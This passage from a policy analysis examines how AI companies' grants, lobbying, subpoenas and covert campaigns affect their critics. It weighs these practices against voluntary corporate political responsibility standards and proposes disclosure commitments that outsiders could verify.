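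Public First Action is not known to have campaigned for a rule that Anthropic opposed, or to have publicly criticised the company after a serious safety failure. If it did either and still received money, that would be better evidence of its independence, and the gifts would look much less like control.

### Google, Microsoft and Meta

In July 2025 Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to fund a $23 million AI training academy run by the American Federation of Teachers, with Microsoft giving more than half. Two months later, OpenAI said that conversations with the union and other groups had informed its People-First fund. Teachers may benefit a great deal from the training, and the union is large enough to survive without the companies' money. But the companies can now point to a teachers' union as a partner when legislators worry about AI in schools.

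Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Meta was helping to fund the Digital Childhood Alliance, which campaigns for laws requiring app stores to check users' ages. Meta openly wants such laws, since they would shift much of the work to Apple and Google. Many parents want them too, but legislators who hear from this child-safety coalition should know that Meta helps fund it.

The most serious allegation about a frontier AI company's money is still that Barry Lynn's team lost its place at New America because of Google's funding. Google denies the allegation. Common Sense Media partnered with OpenAI and still opposed it, although it is not known to have received a grant from the company.

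### Whether to take the money

The case for accepting a grant is strongest when the recipient has no role in AI policy. Dollar For has helped cancel more than $150 million in medical debt, and its patients would gain nothing if it refused OpenAI's money on principle. Small charities can also use unrestricted grants for rent and salaries, which they often struggle to find donors to fund. Groups that work on AI could learn from the company's engineers.

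Critics of OpenAI's restructuring have another argument for accepting Foundation grants. They said that the wealth built up under OpenAI's charity belonged to the public. On that view, a community group that takes a grant is receiving a little of what already belonged to the public, and it owes the company no gratitude.

An advocacy group has more to lose, because officials listen to it partly because it is independent. In 2011, the gay-rights organisation GLAAD endorsed AT&T's attempt to buy T-Mobile without mentioning that AT&T funded it. Bertrand and colleagues recount that GLAAD's president and six board members resigned after the connection became public. GLAAD might have endorsed the merger without the money, but it could no longer prove that. A group that expects to testify about OpenAI or Anthropic should refuse their money unless it can show that the grant leaves it free to disagree.

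### Safeguards

Publishing the grant agreement is the easiest protection, and it would show whether a company had bought silence or a right to approve statements. It wouldn't reveal self-censorship, which can happen without any clause in the agreement. An explicit right to criticise helps more, because staff can point to it when a nervous director wants to soften a report. OpenAI accepted something similar when it let the child-safety researchers it funded in 2026 publish negative findings. But the company can still decline to renew the grant, as Peabody did in St. Louis. Paying several years of funding upfront would reduce that threat.

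A limit on the share of a group's funding that can come from any one donor addresses the group's dependence on that donor. Public First Action could probably meet a limit of 50%, but not one of 10%. Strict limits are hard for new groups to meet because they often begin with one donor. Many AI safety nonprofits could not meet them either, because a few philanthropists supply so much of the field's money.

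Pooled funds address the problem of selection by taking the choice of recipients away from the donor. Humanity AI, which is led by 10 philanthropies according to its *Open Call for Proposals* (2026), offered $10 million in September 2026. The call covers efforts to "challenge AI that doesn't serve communities". A company could pay into a fund like this and give up any say over the grants. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to a joint AI Safety Fund in 2023, but it pays for technical research, not advocacy. If only AI companies contributed to a fund, they would still share interests, so independent people would need to choose the recipients.

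A legislator cannot learn from any of these measures who funded the group that is testifying. Without detailed records, corporate grants are "virtually undetectable by private citizens and civil servants", according to the economists, as quoted by Chicago Booth. A group that writes a letter supporting or opposing a bill could name in it every company that has a stake in the bill and funded the group that year or the year before. Bertrand and colleagues looked for an effect of grants in those two years and found one. The disclosure would take one sentence, and groups that take no company money could write "none".

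## Standards for responsible corporate political conduct

A company can obey every law on lobbying, elections and lawsuits and still treat its opponents unfairly. Corporate political responsibility refers to the standards a company should meet when it lobbies, campaigns or funds others to do so. Five published standards, all voluntary for companies, are relevant to the disputes over AI. A company that follows all five must be open about whom it pays to speak and leave its opponents free to respond.

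### Who wrote the standards

The Erb Institute, a University of Michigan centre that studies business and sustainability, began bringing business leaders together in 2021 to help write the Erb Principles, which it launched in 2023, according to *The Erb Principles for Corporate Political Responsibility* (Lyon and Doty, 2023). *Corporate Political Activity Decision-Making Framework* (Morrison, 2023) lists five initial supporters, of which IBM was the only technology company.

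Two consultants wrote Carnstone's *The Responsible Lobbying Framework* (2020) with support from the Meridian Institute, a nonprofit. It grew out of talks in which civil-society groups wanted to hold their corporate partners to account. Although the document is about openness, the terms of those talks remain confidential, according to The Good Lobby's *Responsible Lobbying Framework* (2024).

The Center for Political Accountability, the nonprofit that Bruce Freed runs, works with the Zicklin Center at the Wharton business school to publish a code on election spending. The final provision of the *CPA-Zicklin Model Code of Conduct for Corporate Political Spending* (2022) required boards to consider the "harm and risks" of their company's spending. The current version, the *CPA-Zicklin Framework for Corporate Political Spending* (2026), uses the milder phrase "impact and risks".

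The other two standards come from international bodies. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, addressed its *Recommendation of the Council on Transparency and Integrity in Lobbying and Influence* (2024) to governments. It also encourages companies and advocacy groups to follow the text, but they have no duty to do so unless a government writes it into law. The anti-corruption group Transparency International welcomed the recommendation in its *Statement on the revised Recommendation of the OECD council* and called on governments to implement it in ways that make influence more equal.

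The strongest protection for critics is in the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *The Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2021), in which independent experts explain how companies should treat human rights defenders. At the time, about 30 companies were known to have policies that mentioned defenders. BP, for example, had promised not to tolerate or contribute to "physical or legal threats" against them. No court or agency enforces the guidance, but a government can impose its own consequences. Canada may refuse trade support to a company that won't cooperate in good faith with the Canadian bodies that handle complaints about business conduct.

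### What they require

Four of the standards cover money a company spends through other organisations. Under the Erb Principles, a company should report its direct political spending and whatever it spends through trade associations or other groups that influence policy on its behalf. The CPA-Zicklin Framework adds that the board should require those groups to report how they used the money and which candidates it helped. The OECD wants governments to make companies disclose attempts to persuade the public through grassroots movements, charities, think tanks or paid experts.

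Carnstone's framework calls for the most disclosure. A company that follows it would name the officials it lobbied, the outcomes it wanted and the documents it gave them, except commercially sensitive ones. OpenAI posted Chris Lehane's August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom on its website, but the framework would also require the company to disclose any amendments to SB 53 that it requested privately.

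The rules about opponents are less detailed. Carnstone says companies should safeguard other groups' opportunity to lobby and should not spend so much that they crowd those groups out, even where such spending is legal. The Erb Principles rule out pressuring or coercing "employees, shareholders or other stakeholders" during political activity. They also commit companies to protect civic freedoms and to argue in good faith from evidence.

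The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights says companies must ensure that their conduct does not lead to retaliation, "legal harassment or any other form of silencing or stigmatisation". They should give human rights defenders a way to raise concerns, guarantee that nobody will suffer for using it, and engage with defenders early as "critical friends".

The UN defines human rights defenders broadly, as anyone who works to protect human rights, alone or with others, but it is debatable how many of the AI companies' critics qualify. Child-safety groups and families suing over suicides fit easily. Groups that fear a catastrophe probably fit too, since they are trying to protect lives, but a coalition concerned mainly with the value of OpenAI's charitable assets is a harder case.

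The UN experts were also writing largely about conduct much worse than anything in the AI disputes. Their leading example is Berta Cáceres, an Indigenous leader in Honduras whom gunmen murdered in 2016 after she led protests against a dam. But the guidance also covers milder treatment, listing smears, surveillance and abusive lawsuits among the risks defenders face.

### The argument for restraint

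The case for these duties has four steps:

1. A company may argue for its own interests and try to defeat bills it dislikes.
2. People who lose a political fight have good reason to accept the result only if they had a fair chance to take part.
3. Some tactics keep opponents from taking part, whether or not they are right.
4. A company should therefore avoid those tactics, even where they are legal.

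Few people dispute that companies may lobby. The US Constitution protects the right to petition the government, as the Erb Institute's *Corporate Political Responsibility in a Captured Economy* points out, and legislators need to hear what a rule would cost.

The economist Milton Friedman argued that a business's only social responsibility was to increase its profits while staying within "the rules of the game", which for him excluded deception and fraud. Lyon and Doty reply that this argument holds only if businesses take the rules as given. A company that lobbies to shape the rules can't defend its methods just by pointing out that it obeys them.

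The second step is more open to doubt, because laws get their authority from elected legislators, and SB 53 would have been just as valid if Encode had never existed. But legislators depend on organised critics to check what a company tells them about its own products, because very few voters have the time or knowledge to do it. In a 2023 OECD survey, 43% of people in member countries already thought their government would probably accept a corporation's demand for a policy that helped its industry but harmed society.

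The third step requires distinguishing between shutting an opponent out and beating one. A useful test is whether the tactic would work just as well against a critic who was right. A factual rebuttal should fail against such a critic. But a subpoena for all of a small group's emails burdens the group equally whether its claims are true or false, and inventing a crowd of angry citizens also works equally well in either case.

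Heavy spending is the hardest case to judge by this test. Advertising can defeat a critic who is right, but it is also ordinary political speech, and Carnstone gives no figure for when spending becomes "disproportionate". Uber and its allies outspent their opponents by roughly ten to one in the Proposition 22 campaign, which probably qualifies. The spending against Alex Bores was probably not disproportionate, because other AI donors spent more to support him.

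Restraint also serves a company's own interests because critics find its mistakes. OpenAI might have kept its restrictive agreements with departing employees much longer if the man who exposed them had been too frightened to speak.

### Objections

Critics of voluntary standards can fairly say that phrases such as "good faith" and "equitable access" are too vague to restrain anyone. Courts also apply vague rules, such as the rule that a subpoena must be proportional, but a judge decides what those rules mean. Under voluntary standards, the company usually judges its own conduct, and the Responsible Lobbying Framework's website invites organisations to do so. The spending rules are specific enough for an outsider to check, but the rules about how to treat opponents are not, so a company that endorses the rules about opponents should also say what it will do differently.

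Another worry is that companies that show restraint will lose to less scrupulous rivals. This objection is strong for spending, because if one AI company stopped funding political groups, its competitors would gain influence with no benefit to its opponents. It is much weaker for deception and intimidation, which seem to have achieved little in the AI disputes. Acutus had hardly any readers and damaged Leading the Future's reputation. OpenAI's subpoena to Encode produced no documents and drew a lot of bad publicity.

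Underhand tactics sometimes work, as the undisclosed payments to an endorser of Proposition 22 may have. When they do, a company that refuses to use them is at a disadvantage. Only a law that binds every competitor solves that problem, which is a good reason for the OECD to have addressed governments.

Companies also complain that nobody holds advocates to the same rules, which is partly true. The Erb, CPA-Zicklin and UN texts set duties for companies but not for advocacy groups. However, Carnstone applies one standard to both, whatever their cause, and the OECD wants disclosure from nonprofits and think tanks as well as businesses.

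Duties of honesty should be the same for everyone, because an advocacy group that ran sockpuppet accounts or hid a funder with a stake in the outcome would mislead the public as badly as a company that did so. Duties about the use of power fall more heavily on companies, because a group with three staff can't overwhelm OpenAI with legal demands. Bad behaviour by one side doesn't excuse bad behaviour by the other, so an insulting blog post about OpenAI would not justify a subpoena to its author.

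### The standards applied to five practices

| Practice | Main requirements | Result in the documented cases | Gaps and conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad subpoenas | No legal harassment (UN guidance); no coercion of stakeholders (Erb Principles) | The questions to Encode about Musk's gifts pass; the demand for everything on SB 53 fails | The OECD text excludes legal representation; the CPA-Zicklin Framework covers only elections |
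| Funding accusations | Good faith and evidence (Erb Principles); no stigmatisation (UN guidance) | OpenAI's question to the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity passes; its remark that competitors were funding its critics in general fails | The OECD favours disclosure of large funders; American law often protects donors' privacy |
| Covert accounts | Disclosure of influence through third parties (Erb Principles, OECD, Carnstone) | The accounts linked to Build American AI fail, but nothing public shows that an AI company ordered them | No clear rule on an executive's personal donation to the group responsible |
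| Negotiated deals | Companies and civil society may lobby together in the public interest (Carnstone) | OpenAI's deal with Common Sense Media passes; the later emails to nonprofits that did not mention OpenAI fail | No explicit duty to publish the terms or include other advocates |
| Grants | Support for civil society (UN guidance); disclosure of money for lobbying (OECD, Carnstone) | OpenAI's published community grants mostly pass | No explicit right for recipients to criticise the donor |

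The standards agree most clearly on covert accounts. OpenAI's June 2026 statement also condemned astroturfing, so the company and its critics accept the same rule on this practice.

The standards differ most on subpoenas. OpenAI could argue that its demands were legal work in a lawsuit and unrelated to lobbying. The OECD recommendation gives that argument some support because it excludes legal representation. Under the same recommendation, governments should protect people who scrutinise lobbying from intimidation and abusive lawsuits, but that passage concerns people who report breaches of lobbying rules, so it fits The Midas Project's investigation of disguised campaigns better than Encode's work on a bill.

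The UN guidance is harder for OpenAI to answer because it concerns effects as well as intentions. A company must ensure that its conduct does not lead to silencing, so OpenAI could not rely solely on its lawyers having thought the requests were routine. If insurers refused to cover Tyler Johnston because of the dispute, that would count against the company. But an overly literal reading of the rule would forbid even a narrow and justified request if it frightened a small group. A fairer reading would also consider whether the company needed the records for its case.

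The conflict over donors' names is less serious than it looks. The OECD has in mind a general disclosure rule that a government would apply to every organisation, including companies, that lobbies above a reasonable threshold. An AI company could quote the OECD to support its demand to know who funds its critics, but the OECD does not recommend that a company use a lawsuit to obtain one opponent's donor list.

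The standards also conflict on grants to charities. Carnstone expects a company to make its intermediaries follow its lobbying policies, and it counts charities the company funds as intermediaries. The rule is sensible for hired lobbyists, but applying it to a children's charity with a grant from OpenAI would create the kind of control that critics of corporate grants fear. The UN experts recommend direct funding for civil-society groups that lack resources, and their guarantee against reprisals suits an independent charity much better. A company could follow both standards by disclosing the grant and giving up any say over what the charity tells legislators.

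None of the standards deals well with executives who spend their own money. The Erb Principles and the CPA-Zicklin Framework forbid managers to use company resources for their personal politics, but Greg Brockman's involvement with Leading the Future raises the opposite problem. The OECD exempts individuals who act in a strictly personal capacity and not in association with others. It also wants senior executives to disclose their membership of outside organisations closely linked to lobbying, but a donor or an informal adviser may not be a member.

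### Ratings and shareholder votes

The Center for Political Accountability's *2025 CPA-Zicklin Index of Corporate Political Disclosure and Accountability* scores large public companies on 24 indicators, using only what the companies publish on their own websites.

| Company | Score, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | 97.1 |
| Meta | 97.1 |
| Microsoft | 85.7 |
| Amazon | 82.9 |
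| Nvidia | 64.3 |
| S&P 500 average | 60.4 |
| Tesla | 0 |
| Palantir | 0 |

The index omits OpenAI and Anthropic because they were private when the Center compiled it. The scores show that Meta and Alphabet explain their election spending and oversight unusually well, but they don't measure how either company treats critics. None of the 24 indicators covers Meta's planted letters about TikTok or its gag order against Sarah Wynn-Williams. Uber also reached the top tier, with 81.4. John Coates, a Harvard law professor, wrote in the foreword that few companies spend on elections without also using less visible methods, including astroturfing.

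The details can still be useful. For example, Microsoft and Nvidia received no credit for disclosing their spending on ballot measures, which have become an important part of AI politics.

AI companies should also be rated on how they treat opponents, preferably by an organisation with no part in the policy fights. OpenAI subpoenaed the Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies' safety practices, and critics of OpenAI publish the *OpenAI Report Card*. Both groups' grades may be accurate, but companies can easily dismiss them because the graders are involved in the fights.

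Shareholders of public companies can press for disclosure by putting proposals to a vote. In 2026, proposals on political spending won 42% support on average, compared with 27.9% for shareholder proposals of all kinds, according to EconoTimes' *Political Spending Disclosure Proposals Draw 42% Support in Broadridge Data* (2026). Proposals with that level of support embarrass a board but rarely pass. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so such a proposal can't pass there without his support.

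Companies have also found it easier to keep shareholder proposals off the ballot. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, has largely stopped telling companies in advance whether it would object to their leaving a proposal out. Six companies then excluded political-spending proposals on their own authority in 2026, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Proxy Season*. One of the shareholders sued, and the company settled by agreeing to adopt part of the proposal.

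OpenAI's outside investors have much less influence of this kind, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors. So far, OpenAI's employees have put more visible pressure on the company over politics than its investors have.

### Commitments an outsider could verify

A company's promise to be transparent means little unless outsiders can tell when the company breaks it. OpenAI wrote in June 2026 that it had made no donations to "political candidates or campaigns", and that it would be transparent if its approach changed. By then it had been funding the committee behind its California ballot measure for months. The statement is accurate only if "campaigns" means candidates' campaigns, and the promise does not say what OpenAI would publish or when.

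An AI company could make these commitments instead:

- It will publish every payment to a political committee, ballot campaign, trade association or advocacy group within 30 days, with the amount. Journalists can compare the list with campaign filings, and recipients can point out omissions.
- Every advertisement, email or post that it pays for, directly or through a contractor, will name the company in the message itself. Anyone who receives an unlabelled one can make it public.
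- It will publish the amendments it requests to AI bills. Legislators will have their own copies.
- If it subpoenas an advocacy group, its lawyers will state which legal claim each request concerns. Within 60 days of an objection, they will withdraw the request in writing or take it to a judge. The group can publish the correspondence.
- It will publish the standard terms of its grants, including an explicit right to criticise the company. Recipients can confirm that their own agreements match.
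- Its senior executives will disclose their donations and advice to groups that campaign on AI. Federal records can confirm gifts to super PACs, though outsiders would have to rely on the recipients to confirm gifts to 501(c)(4) groups and unpaid advice.
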